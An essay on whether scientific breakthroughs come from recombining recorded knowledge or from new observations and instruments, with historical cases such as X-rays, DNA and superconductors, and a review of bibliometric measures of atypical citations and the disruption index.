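This is consistent with Arthur's remark that inventing something means finding it in what previously exists, because he counts natural effects among the things that exist. For example, radio waves bounced off metal long before anyone thought of radar. But the argument about AI concerns the existing record, and an effect can exist for billions of years without being recorded.

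Even a recorded effect can go unused. John Tyndall noticed in 1876 that a mould stopped bacteria from growing, and André Gratia noticed the same thing in the 1920s, before Alexander Fleming did in 1928. Of the three, Fleming saw a possible treatment in it, and it still took 13 years and a team of biochemists to produce usable penicillin. A well-read person could perhaps have started that work decades earlier.

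The effects Arthur describes don't have to be physical. For example, multiplying two waves with frequencies of 1,000 and 1,010 kilohertz produces new waves at the difference, 10 kilohertz, and the sum, 2,010 kilohertz. Radio engineers use this to shift signals to a convenient frequency, and it can be derived on paper with trigonometry. So a system could discover some new effects without observing the world.

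### From X-rays to the structure of DNA

In November 1895 Wilhelm Röntgen was running electricity through a glass tube with most of the air pumped out. He had covered the tube with black cardboard, yet a nearby fluorescent screen glowed. Physicists had used such tubes for decades, and both the tubes and the screen were already described in the literature. Maxwell's theory also allowed for light of much shorter wavelength than anyone had seen. But no one had reported that these tubes gave off rays that could pass through cardboard and flesh.

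Others had produced X-rays without knowing it. Arthur Goodspeed and William Jennings accidentally made an X-ray photograph in Philadelphia in 1890 and understood it only after reading about Röntgen. Once Röntgen had described the effect, a use for it was obvious. The article he circulated within two months included a picture of the bones in his wife's hand.

The next step depended much more on reading. Light spreads into a pattern when it passes through a grating whose lines are about as far apart as the light's wavelength. By 1912, many physicists suspected that X-rays were very short waves and that the atoms in a crystal sat in regular rows, about the right distance apart to act as a grating. Max von Laue combined these ideas and proposed shining X-rays through a crystal. Alexander Krauss's *Discovery tools* (2026), a study of how scientists develop new methods, notes that the experiment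 needed only an X-ray tube, a small crystal and a photographic plate, all cheap.

A good enough reader could have made Laue's proposal but could not have known it would work. Some physicists thought X-rays were particles, and some of Laue's colleagues expected heat to shake the atoms too much for a pattern to form. Walter Friedrich and Paul Knipping tried it and found a pattern of spots on the photographic plate.

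William Henry Bragg and his son Lawrence then used X-rays to measure crystals. X-rays reflected by neighbouring layers of atoms reinforce each other when

nλ = 2d sin θ

where λ is the wavelength, d is the distance between layers, θ is the angle between the beam and the layers, and n is a whole number. For example, X-rays of 0.154 nanometres reflect strongly from layers 0.282 nanometres apart, as in rock salt, at an angle of about 16 degrees. Anyone who knows the wavelength and measures the angle can calculate the distance.

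Many chemists expected rock salt to consist of pairs of sodium and chlorine atoms. The Braggs found instead that each atom had six equally close neighbours of the other kind. William Barlow had suggested this arrangement, among several others, in the 1880s by considering how spheres pack together. As with the Wrights' lift calculation, the right answer was already in print, but it took a measurement to identify it.

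By 1952, chemists knew what DNA was made of, and Erwin Chargaff had reported that two of its four bases occur in roughly equal amounts, as do the other two. Some X-ray pictures had been published. Linus Pauling, perhaps the leading structural chemist, worked largely from published material and proposed an incorrect structure with three strands. James Watson and Francis Crick also built models from known chemistry, but they had seen unpublished results from Rosalind Franklin's laboratory. These included a much clearer X-ray picture, which indicated a helix, and measurements suggesting that the molecule's strands ran in opposite directions.

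The search for DNA's structure allows an unusually close comparison between Pauling, who had mainly the published record, and Watson and Crick, who also had new observations. The comparison is imperfect because Pauling's structure also contained a chemical mistake that more careful reading could have caught. The double helix itself then became a component of other methods, including PCR.

### From a warmer superconductor to cables and magnets

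A superconductor carries electric current without resistance. Heike Kamerlingh Onnes discovered the effect in mercury in 1911, three years after he first made liquid helium, which let him cool metals further than anyone before him. Physicists took 46 years to explain it correctly, according to the philosopher Samuel Schindler's *Two Types of Natural Kind Discovery* (2025). Meanwhile, the temperatures at which superconductors worked rose slowly. The table gives them in kelvin, which start from absolute zero (−273 °C).

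| Year | Material | Superconducts below |
|---|---|---|
| 1911 | Mercury | 4 K |
| 1973 | Niobium and germanium | 23 K |
| 1986 | Lanthanum, barium and copper oxide | About 35 K |
| 1987 | Yttrium, barium and copper oxide | 93 K |

In 1985, past research was a poor guide to the next advance in superconductivity. Many physicists believed that superconductivity was impossible much above 30 K, and most looked for it in metals rather than in oxides, which are ceramics and usually conduct badly. A French group that included Claude Michel and Bernard Raveau had already published work on the oxide of lanthanum, barium and copper that turned out to superconduct. They had made it because they were interested in its use as a catalyst, and had measured how well it conducted only down to −100 °C, almost 140 degrees too warm to see it superconduct.

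Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller, at IBM in Zurich, had been testing other oxides for more than two years without success when Bednorz read the French paper. They made a version of the compound, cooled it, and in early 1986 saw its resistance drop. A machine could have suggested the same test from the same paper, but it could not have worked out the result from any theory. Physicists still don't have an adequate theory of these materials, as Schindler notes, so nobody can fully derive the result even now.

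An observation led to the following year's jump to 93 K, which came from swapping one known element for another. Paul Chu's group in Houston found that squeezing the oxide raised the temperature at which it superconducted. Chu reasoned that replacing lanthanum with a smaller atom would squeeze the crystal from within, and with Maw-Kuen Wu's group in Alabama he found that yttrium worked. Because nitrogen boils at 77 K, engineers could now cool a superconductor with cheap liquid nitrogen instead of liquid helium.

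Engineers already knew what they wanted to build because they had been making magnets from older superconductors for years. But the new materials were brittle, and in 1988 researchers at IBM showed that current passes poorly between crystal grains that point in different directions. Nobody could have read about this problem in these materials three years earlier. To solve it, manufacturers adapted known techniques for growing thin films to coat metal tape with well-aligned grains. Such tape now goes into power cables and very strong magnets, including a 20-tesla magnet for fusion research that MIT and the company Commonwealth Fusion Systems tested in 2021.

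At the level of chemical elements, even the 93 K superconductor was a recombination, because yttrium, barium, copper and oxygen were all known. A program listing mixtures in 1985 would have included this one, but 60 metals give 34,220 sets of three, even before one chooses proportions and baking temperatures. Bednorz and Müller's 1986 observation that copper oxides superconduct at unusually high temperatures was new at any level of description, and without it there was little reason to test yttrium, barium and copper before the other sets.

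### How often discoveries depended on new tools

In the 1960s, the historian of science Derek de Solla Price argued that new laboratory tools and techniques often come before theories and shape them (*Scientific tools and Innovation*, 2026). The same paper reports that big research facilities yield more novel and interdisciplinary knowledge, although they may attract more ambitious projects in the first place. *The exploration of the unknown* (2009) notes that most of the phenomena studied with modern telescopes were unknown 50 years earlier. Astronomers found many of them with increasingly powerful radio instruments, often while working on something else.

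*Redefining the scientific method* (Krauss, 2024) has the broadest data. It covers 761 major discoveries, including all 533 that had won a Nobel Prize in science by 2022 and 228 others from textbooks. Every discovery used what Krauss calls a sophisticated method or instrument. This is less impressive than it sounds, because he counts mathematics and statistics as methods, and 62 per cent of the discoveries used statistical methods.

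He found that the discoverers collected observations in 94 per cent of cases and ran an experiment in 75 per cent. The remaining 6 per cent needed neither, as with Roger Penrose's mathematical proof about black holes. But the 94 per cent includes cases where people used observations to check an idea they already had, so the share of discoveries that began with something unexpected must be lower.

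Krauss (2026) found that 149 of the 533 prizewinning discoveries, or 28 per cent, were themselves new methods or instruments. He identified ten tools, among them X-ray diffraction and the electron microscope, that each led to at least four later prizes. PCR contributed to ten major discoveries. He concludes that a major new tool sharply raises the chance of new discoveries. That is plausible, but a list of prizes leaves out the tools that led to nothing interesting, so we can't use it to estimate how much the chance rises.

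In *Predictable serendipity* (2026), Krauss finds that about one in six major discoveries involved a reported moment of serendipity. He argues that these moments typically follow soon after a powerful new tool, and that others could have used the tool to find the same thing. Röntgen's tube, one of his examples, doesn't fit the first claim, because such tubes had been around for decades. Goodspeed and Jennings's photograph does support the idea that other people could have found X-rays.

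To tell surprises from confirmations, we need to know whether the theory or the observation came first. Lists of surprising finds, such as the one from X-rays to graphene in *Polydoxon Transformations and Scientific Reward in Physics* (2026), show that surprises happen but not how often. Schindler went through the official citations for every physics prize from 1972 to 2024. Of 71 achievements, 27 were instruments or techniques and 33 were discoveries of a new kind of thing or a new property. Physicists observed 19 of those 33 before explaining them and had predicted the other 14.

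A perfect reader would have missed fewer than 19 of the 33 discoveries, because Schindler counts a discovery as observed first if the experimenters didn't use the relevant theory, even when it existed. He gives three examples, including the faint radiation left over from the early universe. The big bang theory, which explains it, dated from the 1940s, but few people took it seriously until physicists detected the radiation by accident in 1965. Without those three, 16 of the 33 remain, or just under half. All 33 are prizewinning discoveries in one science, so the proportion may be quite different elsewhere.

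Two larger datasets give weaker evidence. Krauss, Rosenfeld and Bornmann (2026), in *The Rising Dominance of Methods Across Science*, used a program to classify more than 3 million papers. They found that the share whose main contribution was a new method doubled from about 20 per cent in 1980 to 40 per cent in 2019. The count includes algorithms and software, and the sharpest rise began around 1990, as computers became cheap, so we can't tell how much of the increase comes from new ways of observing the world.

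Verhoeven, Bakker and Veugelers (2015), in *Measuring technological novelty with patent-based indicators*, found that patents were especially likely to be among the most highly cited if they had both a new combination and new origins, meaning links between fields of knowledge that nobody had connected before. We would expect this if new science supplies valuable components, but a connection to a scientific field can be new even when the science is old.

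### Are instruments recombinations too?

Someone who thinks that all discovery is recombination can reasonably reply to this evidence that people build instruments out of existing parts. Galileo's telescope was two lenses in a tube. Krauss describes X-ray crystallography as a combination of X-ray methods and crystal analysis. He recommends looking for more combinations of this kind, such as machine learning with chromatography, which separates chemical mixtures.

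The cyclotron, an early particle accelerator, is an even better example. Arthur describes how Ernest Lawrence came across a paper by Rolf Wideröe that proposed accelerating charged particles through a long row of tubes. Lawrence calculated that the row would have to be impractically long. But he knew that a magnetic field makes charged particles travel in circles, so he could send them through the same two chambers repeatedly. He got the idea from reading, a calculation and some standard physics.

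The claim that instruments are recombinations is largely right, but it doesn't follow that the phenomena they reveal are recombinations too. Before 1610, someone who knew everything about lenses could have worked out from that knowledge that a telescope would make Jupiter look bigger, but not that Jupiter had four moons nobody had seen.

Describing Galileo's discovery as a combination of a telescope with Jupiter, or Röntgen's as a combination of a tube with a screen, raises the problem of grain again, because by that standard every event is a recombination. Even if we accept these descriptions, someone who knows the parts may not be able to predict the result.

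A stronger objection is that people can sometimes predict what an instrument will show. Physicists predicted the Higgs boson almost 50 years before the Large Hadron Collider detected it in 2012, and 13 other discoveries in Schindler's data followed a prediction. In these cases, the record already contained much of the content of the discovery. But it also contained many predictions that turned out to be false, and physicists couldn't derive the Higgs boson's mass from the theory.

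Testing a combination differs from observing something new partly in degree, because the result of a test can also be uncertain. The Wrights couldn't work out the lift of their wings from published data, and Mullis couldn't be sure how well PCR would pick out one gene. Still, they knew what they were measuring and roughly what the possible answers were. Röntgen saw a screen glow unexpectedly, and the glow didn't answer any question he had asked. A system that proposes combinations and receives scores for them could handle the Wrights' problem, but it might not even notice an unexpected phenomenon like the one Röntgen saw.

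### What reading can supply and what needs an experiment

A system that could only read might still have contributed a lot to these discoveries. It could have proposed Laue's experiment and Lawrence's accelerator, suggested cooling the French oxide, and pointed out Tyndall's mould. Someone else would have had to test each idea. The system might also have lacked the practical knowledge that Arthur considers essential for working with newly discovered effects, such as which methods are likely to fail. He thinks laboratories build up this knowledge over decades, and that it reaches textbooks only later.

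According to Google DeepMind's *Conjecture machines*, AI agents can run code, use scientific software and search the literature. With code, a system can discover mathematical effects like the one radio engineers use, and work out the consequences of known physical laws. But it can't discover that a material superconducts if no known law implies that it does.

Past observations can, however, make many future ones unnecessary. Determining the structure of one protein by X-ray crystallography can take years and cost about $100,000, according to Google DeepMind (2024). Its AlphaFold system learned from structures that researchers had measured over several decades, and its database now contains predicted structures for 200 million proteins. A model trained on chemistry alone, without those measured structures, would have had far less to learn from. AlphaFold therefore supports the claim that models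 can go well beyond recorded observations in a field with plenty of examples, but it doesn't show that they could have done so without the measurements.

Giving an AI system a laboratory removes the barrier in principle, but laboratory work is slow. In Schindler's data, when the observation came first, the correct explanation followed after a median of one year, whereas the median gap from prediction to observation was 38 years. Faster theorising would therefore typically save little time, while faster experiments could save decades. The 38-year median is probably longer than normal, because Nobel committees may favour predictions that were unusually hard to test. Some of that delay was also spent waiting for a better instrument, which a system that is good at recombination might help to design.

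Some instruments cost far less than the Large Hadron Collider. Krauss estimates that most of his ten tools cost less than $1,000 to develop in today's money, although his figures seem to cover mainly materials, not salaries or an existing laboratory. An automated laboratory could afford to try many cheap ideas of this kind.

What an automated laboratory would find depends on what it records. *The exploration of the unknown* warns astronomers against dismissing odd results as instrument faults and against rejecting proposals that don't predict what they will find. An automated laboratory that measured only whether each sample met a target would make both mistakes. If Röntgen's laboratory had worked this way, with the brightness of the tube as its target, it would have had no reason to record the screen.

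## Unusual combinations of references in scientific papers and their citation impact

Much of science is never patented, so researchers who study combinations in science mostly look at the references in papers. A paper that cites both a chemistry journal and a medical journal has presumably drawn on both subjects. If few other papers cite those two journals together, the combination is unusual, and researchers can check whether papers with unusual combinations are cited more often.

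### Comparing pairs of journals with chance

*Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact* (Uzzi, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2013) counts how often papers cite each pair of journals together, using 17.9 million papers published between 1950 and 2000. One example is a 1980 chemistry paper on how to make five compounds found in cannabis. It cites 11 articles, which make 11 × 10/2 = 55 pairs. Three of the articles appeared in *Tetrahedron*, a chemistry journal, and two in *Experientia*, a general science journal, so six of the 55 pairs join those two journals. The reference lists of all papers published in 1980 contain 454 such pairs.

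To find out how many pairs would occur by chance, Uzzi and colleagues shuffled the citations. A program repeatedly took two citations and swapped the papers they pointed to, provided that both citing papers came from the same year and so did both cited papers. After enough swaps, every paper still had as many references and as many citations as before, but its references no longer had anything to do with its subject. They made ten shuffled copies of the whole database, with 302 million citations in each. In these copies, *Tetrahedron* and *Experientia* formed 256 pairs on average. The score for a pair of journals is

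z = (observed − expected) / standard deviation

where the standard deviation measures how much the count varied among the ten copies. This pair scored 21.55, which implies a standard deviation of about 9.2, since (454 − 256)/9.2 is roughly 21.5. A positive score means that a pair is more common than chance predicts, and a negative score means that it is rarer. The cannabis paper also cites an article about a toxin from the journal *Life Sciences*, and *Tetrahedron* with *Life Sciences* scored −17.67.

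Raw counts of journal pairs would be misleading. The *Journal of the American Chemical Society* and *Life Sciences* formed 469 pairs in 1980, slightly more than *Tetrahedron* and *Experientia*. But papers cite the first two journals so often that chance would have produced 3,147 pairs, which makes the combination very unusual.

Uzzi and colleagues summarise the scores of all of a paper's reference pairs with two numbers. The median is the middle score, so it describes the bulk of the pairs. The 10th percentile is the score that a tenth of the pairs fall below, so it describes the most unusual ones. An average would mix the two up, because a paper whose pairs are all slightly unusual could have the same average as one that adds a few very unusual pairs to a standard list.

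One or a few references can be enough to push a paper's 10th percentile below zero. A reference to a remote journal can form an unusual pair with every other reference, so in a list of 11, one such reference can make 10 of the 55 pairs unusual, or 18 per cent. In a list of 40, it would take about three. Some papers may therefore count as unusual because of one passing citation.

### Conventional papers with a few unusual pairs

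Most papers were very conventional. In the 1990s, half of them had a median score above 99.5, and fewer than 3 per cent had a median below zero. About 41 per cent had a 10th-percentile score below zero.

Uzzi and colleagues called a paper a hit if it was among the top 5 per cent by citations received within eight years. They divided papers into four groups by whether a paper's median was in the upper or lower half of all papers and whether its 10th percentile was below zero. The last column of the table follows from the two before it.

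| Bulk of the references | Unusual pairs | Share of papers | Hits per 100 papers | Share of all hits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More conventional half | Yes | 6.7% | 9.11 | 12% |
| More conventional half | No | 44% | 5.82 | 51% |
| Less conventional half | Yes | 26% | 5.33 | 28% |
| Less conventional half | No | 23% | 2.05 | 9% |

Papers that added some unusual pairs of references to a very conventional list were nearly twice as likely as the average paper to become hits. But there were few such papers, so they made up only about an eighth of all hits. About 60 per cent of hits had no unusual pairs by this measure.

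The "less conventional half" is also a relative term. Almost all the papers in it had medians above zero, so most of their reference pairs were still more common than expected by chance. The table therefore provides very little evidence about papers that combine remote subjects throughout, because there were hardly any.

The advantage of unusual pairs held at every level of conventionality, and hits were most common around the 85th to 95th percentile of conventionality. Uzzi and colleagues suggest that authors benefit from doing something distinctive in an area where many scientists are active. A busy field also contains more people who might cite a paper, so part of the benefit of conventionality may come from a larger audience rather than from better ideas.

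Papers by three or more authors were 37.7 per cent more likely than solo papers to include unusual pairs. The 10th percentile was below zero for 36.1 per cent of papers with one author, 39.8 per cent with two and 49.7 per cent with three or more. Median scores were about the same for teams and solo authors. This fits the idea that collaborators bring knowledge from different fields. But these are raw percentages, and teams are more common in some fields than in others. Larger teams may also take on projects that need more kinds of expertise.

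We can't infer from the hit rates how often a machine's unusual combinations would succeed, because the rates cover only published papers, whose authors had some reason to bring the ideas together. A program that paired remote subjects without such a reason would presumably do much worse.

### Differences between fields and journals

Kevin Boyack and Richard Klavans objected in *Atypical combinations are confounded by disciplinary effects* (2014) that differences between fields and the influence of particular journals distort the results. Fields differ in how widely their authors cite and in how many citations a typical paper gets. Journals such as *Nature* and *Science* publish work on almost every subject, so a pair of cited journals that includes one of them reveals little about which subjects a paper combines.

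Uzzi and colleagues' checks largely answer the objection about fields. When they compared papers only with others in the same field, across 243 fields, those with unusual pairs were still more likely to be hits. When they ranked the four groups within each field, conventional papers with unusual pairs had the highest hit rate in 64 per cent of fields and came first or second in 86 per cent.

Neither these checks nor replications that use journals in the same way solve the problem with multi-subject journals. Ke, Pan and Mao (2025), in *The geography of novel and atypical research*, reproduced the link between atypicality and citations in a different database with almost 38 million papers. They also count Boyack and Klavans among those who confirmed the method with other data, though not through an exact replication. There is little doubt that the pattern exists, but repeating it doesn't settle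 whether unusual pairs of journals are a good measure of unusual ideas.

### Pairs that no paper had cited before

Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017), in *Bias against novelty in science*, looked for pairs of journals that no earlier paper had cited together, rather than pairs that were merely rare. According to Fontana, Iori and colleagues (2020), in *New and atypical combinations*, the 2017 study covered 661,643 papers from 2001, checked each pair against the previous 20 years, and found no new pair in about 88 per cent of papers.

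For the rest, the score is higher the less similar the newly paired journals are. Two journals are similar if papers tend to cite them alongside the same other journals. Each new pair adds 1 minus its similarity to the score, so a paper with two new pairs, whose similarities are 0.1 and 0.6, scores 0.9 + 0.4 = 1.3.

Papers with new pairs varied more in their citation counts, but they were more likely to be among the most highly cited, and they attracted more attention from other fields. They tended to appear in less prestigious journals and took longer to be recognized. Jacques Mairesse and Michele Pezzoni found a similar delay for French physicists' papers. Anyone who judges new combinations by their early citations, for example to train a model that selects promising ideas, would therefore undervalue them.

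*Do we measure novelty when we analyze unusual combinations of cited references?* (Bornmann, Tekles and colleagues, 2019) explains that a new pair of journals counts only if at least one other paper cites the same two journals together within the next three years. This rule removes accidental pairings, but it also removes combinations that nobody took up, so the remaining papers probably make first-time combinations look more successful than they are.

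Using journals as the components raises the problem of grain here too. Fontana and colleagues describe a paper that cites an economics article in *Science* along with an article in *Research Policy*. The first paper to do so makes a new pair, but a later one that cites *Research Policy* and a genetics article in *Science* doesn't, because the journals are the same. Conversely, a new specialist journal creates many new pairs, even if it covers an old subject.

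### Comparing the scores with experts' opinions

Bornmann and colleagues tested whether experts consider papers with high scores novel. They used F1000Prime, a service on which biomedical researchers recommend papers and attach tags such as "new finding", and collected 23,206 papers from 2013 to 2015. They measured atypicality with a version by You-Na Lee, John Walsh and Jian Wang, which divides each pair's observed count by its expected count. The table shows the change in the number of tags when a score rises by one standard deviation.

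| Experts' tag | Atypical pairs | First-time pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Suggests a new drug target | +59% | −4% |
| New technique | +29% | 0% |
| Interesting hypothesis | +18% | +2% |
| New finding | +7% | −4% |
| Challenges established views | −10% | +2% |
| Confirms earlier work | −13% | −1% |
| Negative results | −20% | −5% |

Atypicality rose with all four tags that suggest novelty and fell with confirmation and negative results, as a measure of novelty should. The score for first-time pairs mostly did not follow this pattern. Bornmann and colleagues therefore recommend using atypicality and question the other score.

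Even the better measure is very weak for judging a single paper. None of the models based on it explained much more than 3 per cent of the variation in a tag, and the main model for "new finding" explained 0.3 per cent. The result for drug targets may also partly reflect the papers' subject matter, since a paper about a drug target has to cite both biology and pharmacology. Bornmann and colleagues acknowledge that experts might have been influenced by how many citations a paper already had.

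Experts were also less likely to tag papers with atypical references as challenging established views. But Lin, Evans and Wu found in *New directions in science emerge from disconnection and discord* (2022) that atypical papers were nearly twice as likely as conventional ones to be disruptive, so we can't tell from the experts' tags whether unusual combinations help overturn accepted ideas.

### Nobel prizes and interdisciplinary physics

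Fontana and colleagues ran a harder test on 230,854 physics papers from 1985 to 2005. They replaced journals with the 846 subject codes that physicists give their papers, which avoids the problem with *Science*. They then looked at 61 papers that were part of Nobel Prize-winning research or appeared on the American Physical Society's lists of milestones.

These papers had the same average atypicality score as the rest, 0.62. Sixteen of the 61 were in the most atypical fifth, where about 12 would be expected by chance. None was in the top 1 per cent, but in a sample this size fewer than one would be expected there. The sample is too small to rule out a modest difference, but these results are hard to reconcile with the idea that great physics usually comes from very unusual combinations of subjects.

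Counting first-time pairs worked even less well, since 44 of the 61 papers had none. Fontana and colleagues also shuffled the references of physics papers from 2005, much as Uzzi and colleagues had done, and rescored each paper using the shuffled references. These meaningless scores predicted citations at least as well as the real ones. The link with citations may therefore come from things the shuffling doesn't change, such as each paper's field and number of references. This is a serious problem for the measure, although the test covered only one year of physics and used subject codes, whereas Wang and colleagues used journals from every field.

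Atypicality passed this test because its relationship with citations changed when the references were shuffled. But Fontana and colleagues argue that atypicality measures how interdisciplinary a paper is, not how novel it is. Its correlation with a standard indicator of interdisciplinarity was 0.91.

That correlation is less damaging than it looks, because the two measures are calculated in nearly the same way. The indicator averages the distances between all the subjects a paper cites, while atypicality picks out the larger distances. The correlation was 0.93 even in the shuffled data, where references mean nothing. Uzzi and colleagues had also checked whether unusual pairs were just pairs from different fields, and found that only about 40 per cent of cross-field pairs were rarer than chance. *Human Genetics* and *Nucleic Acids Research* belong to different fields but are cited together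 far more often than chance would predict (a score of 3,386), whereas the *New England Journal of Medicine* and *Brain Research* are cited together less often (−121). So atypicality measures how unfamiliar a mixture of subjects is, not only whether a paper crosses a boundary between fields. Fontana and colleagues are still right that a paper can be highly original without mixing subjects. Cooling atoms with laser light, which won the 1997 Nobel Prize, came from research that was not very interdisciplinary.

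They also found that citations rose with atypicality up to a point and then fell. Uzzi and colleagues couldn't have seen this in their four groups, which show only whether a paper has unusual pairs, not how unusual they are. If the decline is general, a model that looked for the most remote combinations would be searching beyond the point where citations peak.

### Looking at the text instead of the references

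Fontana and colleagues conclude that researchers should look for novelty in a paper's content. Several groups have tried this, including Feng Shi and James Evans, who score how surprising a paper's combination of topics is, as well as its combination of journals.

*Measuring the Novelty of Biomedical Papers Using the Latent Distances between Knowledge Units* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) scores papers using the subject terms that the US National Library of Medicine attaches to them. The distance between two terms combines three measures: how far apart they are in a network of terms that appear on the same papers (weighted 75 per cent), how much their meanings differ, as measured by a language model (7 per cent), and how far apart they are in the library's hierarchy (18 per cent). A paper's score is the share of its pairs of terms that belong to the most distant tenth of all pairs, so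 a paper with three pairs, one of them in that tenth, scores 0.33.

Zhao and colleagues tested the score on 874 *PLoS ONE* papers that experts had tagged as novel on the same recommendation service that Bornmann and colleagues used. They matched each one with an untagged paper from the same issue and field with the same number of authors. The tagged papers scored 0.138 on average and the untagged papers 0.135. The gap was larger for papers tagged as having an interesting hypothesis, which scored 0.157 against 0.135. The matching was repeated five times and the results pooled, so each tagged paper counts five times, which probably makes these small differences look more certain than they are.

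They also tested Uzzi and colleagues' score on *PLoS ONE* papers. Papers tagged as hypotheses, drug targets or techniques were more atypical than their matches, as expected, but papers tagged as new findings were slightly less atypical. Bornmann and colleagues had found the opposite, but they compared recommended papers with each other, while most of the untagged papers in the newer study had probably never been recommended.

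Subject terms have the same hindsight problem as patent codes. For instance, the library introduced the term "Heme-Binding Proteins" in 2020 and then added it to a paper from 2012. Zhao and colleagues left out terms introduced after 2019, but they scored papers from 2007 to 2015 using network distances calculated from papers published up to 2019. If a paper made a new combination that later became popular, the two terms would have moved closer together by 2019, and the paper would look less novel than it was when it was published.

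In *Beyond Citations* (2025), Sam Arts, Nicola Melluso and Reinhilde Veugelers instead search titles and abstracts for words and phrases that no earlier paper had used, and for new combinations of old words. They then count how often later papers reuse them. They report that these measures identify Nobel-winning papers better than citation-based measures do.

This approach could help separate originations from recombinations, because a new component often gets a new name. But scientists also rename old things, and they can use an existing name for a new phenomenon. The word "superconductivity", for example, was 75 years old when Bednorz and Müller found superconductivity in copper oxides.

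### What cited journals can show

A reference list records what authors chose to acknowledge, which can differ a lot from what they drew on. Uzzi and colleagues mention that Newton presented his laws of gravitation using conventional geometry, although his newly invented calculus had been important in reaching them. Darwin began *On the Origin of Species* with the familiar subject of breeding dogs, cattle and birds. Authors may therefore cite conventional work partly to make a strange idea easier to accept.

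Authors also draw on sources that aren't published. Iman Tahamtan and Lutz Bornmann interviewed researchers who had written landmark papers in bibliometrics, the statistical study of publications, and concluded that the ideas for those papers came from practical problems and discussions with colleagues. The interviewees used references mainly to place an idea in its field. Bibliometrics is a small and unusual field, but many of IDEO's ideas also came from conversations and from objects in the office.

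Even a complete list of a paper's sources would not show how the author combined them. Fontana and colleagues compare this to butane and isobutane, which both consist of four carbon and ten hydrogen atoms but have different properties because the atoms are arranged differently. Two papers could cite exactly the same journals, and one could still contain a much better idea.

A reference list also can't contain what an experiment found. One of the milestone papers in physics reported a superconductor that works at 93 K. It could cite only earlier work, so its score describes how unusual that mixture of earlier work was, and would have been the same if the sample had shown no superconductivity. The method treats every paper as a combination of the work it cites, including papers that report a phenomenon nobody had seen before. Researchers can use it to compare unusual combinations with ordinary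 ones, but not to find out how many discoveries are recombinations.

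## Whether breakthroughs combine ideas or replace them

Li, Lin and Wu (2025) argue in *Innovation by Displacement* that breakthroughs happen when a new idea replaces a dominant older one that served the same purpose. They think the older ideas people give up because of a paper matter more than the fields it drew on. A reference list can show those fields, but not which ideas were given up.

Combining ideas with different purposes rarely has this effect. A microwave oven with a built-in television would be new, but it wouldn't replace televisions or microwave ovens. So Li and his co-authors expect breakthroughs to come from people who work closely on a field's central idea and look for places where it fails. They think most research extends dominant ideas instead, and that this explains why breakthroughs haven't multiplied as Weitzman's model would predict.

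### Turing's seven references

Their main example is Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computation. The mathematicians David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann had asked whether a mechanical procedure could decide if any given statement of logic is provable. Turing imagined a machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape by following a fixed list of rules. He argued that such machines could do any calculation a person could do by rule, and proved that none of them could decide provability for every statement.

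Turing cited only seven works: Kurt Gödel's 1931 paper on statements that formal systems can't prove, three papers by Alonzo Church and Stephen Kleene, and three textbooks. Any young logician would have cited them. Li and colleagues conclude that the surprise was Turing's use of these sources to replace an account of logic based on symbols with one based on machines.

The seven references do show that a great paper can have ordinary sources. It's less clear that Turing replaced Gödel, whose theorems answered a different question and are still standard. The closest rival to Turing's machine was Church's lambda calculus, a notation Church had used slightly earlier to answer Hilbert's question. Li and colleagues themselves gave those two as an example of equivalent ideas in their 2024 article.

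### Measuring replacement with citations

To study replacement on a large scale, they use the disruption index, which Russell Funk and Jason Owen-Smith introduced for patents in 2017. The formula is

D = (N_a − N_b) / (N_a + N_b + N_c)

where N_a is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, N_b is the number that cite both, and N_c is the number that cite only the references. Suppose eight later papers cite only the paper, two cite it along with one of its references, and ten cite only the references. The index is then (8 − 2)/(8 + 2 + 10) = 0.3, which would put the paper in roughly the top 1 per cent. If two cited it alone and eight cited it with its references, it would score −0.3.

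Citations are very unequal, so a single popular reference usually dominates this calculation. Li and colleagues therefore use the approximation

D ≈ d / (1 + b)

where d is (N_a − N_b) divided by the paper's own citations, and b is the number of citations of its most-cited reference divided by the paper's own. In the example d is 6/10, and if the most-cited reference also has ten citations, b is 1 and D is again 0.3. In effect, the index compares a paper with its most-cited reference. For Turing that was Gödel's paper, which is why Gödel appears in their account as the one he replaced.

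### Unusual references and lower disruption

Across 41 million papers published since 1965, those with more unusual pairs of references had lower disruption scores on average. This was true in every broad field, period and team size examined. It was also true when the measure of unusual pairings was replaced with the greatest distance between any two fields that a paper cites.

They then used a language model to compare the topics of 136,831 highly cited papers with those of their most-cited references. Papers with unusual references tended to be further in topic from their most-cited reference. An ecology paper on migrating birds, for example, most prominently cited a standard statistical method. Among papers with positive disruption scores, the more disruptive ones were closer to their most-cited reference. One of these, a 1972 paper on identifying the chemicals in lichens, improved on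 a method from 1970.

To check whether scientists who like unusual combinations simply differ from those who write disruptive papers, Li and colleagues compared two versions of each of 2,461 works, such as a conference paper and a later journal article. When the second version had more atypical references, its disruption score tended to be lower. A rise of 10 points in atypicality went with a fall of about 0.009 in disruption. That is tiny on a scale from −1 to 1, but only 5 per cent of papers score above 0.02.

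However, the direction of the result depends on how one summarises a paper's references. Lin, Evans and Wu, two of whom also worked on the 2025 study, had earlier found that 61 per cent of highly atypical papers were disruptive, compared with 36 per cent of conventional ones. They used each paper's median pair of references, whereas the 2025 study used the 10th percentile, which picks out a paper's most unusual pairs.

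Li and colleagues say the earlier study conflated novelty with conventionality. But a paper whose typical pair of references is unusual seems at least as good an example of distant recombination as one that adds a few odd references to a standard list. Such papers make up only 2.3 per cent of the total, so they hardly affect an overall correlation. Leibel and Bornmann (2023), in *What do we know about the disruption index in scientometrics?*, also report that only some types of novelty go with higher disruption.

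### The effect of longer reference lists

A more mundane explanation for the negative correlation is that citing a popular work can lower a paper's score without changing its idea. Suppose the paper that scored 0.3 also cited a statistics textbook that 180 other papers cite. Its score would fall to (8 − 2)/(8 + 2 + 190) = 0.03.

In *The disruption index is biased by citation inflation*, Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2023) showed this on a larger scale by simulating a growing literature. Longer reference lists alone lowered the index, because they are more likely to include a very highly cited paper. Capping the length of the lists made the scores much more stable. Their follow-up, *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (2024), found that larger teams score lower on the index, but after adjusting for citations and the length of the reference list, teams of nine or more scored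 slightly higher than single authors.

This is a serious problem for the comparison of versions, because authors often add references when they revise. In one of the pairs, the list grew from 11 references to 47. A longer list is also more likely to include a remote field, which raises the alternative measure based on the distance between fields. Comparing papers within the same field or period doesn't solve this, since their lists still differ in length. Some of the negative correlation therefore probably comes from list length alone, though nobody has shown that all of it does.

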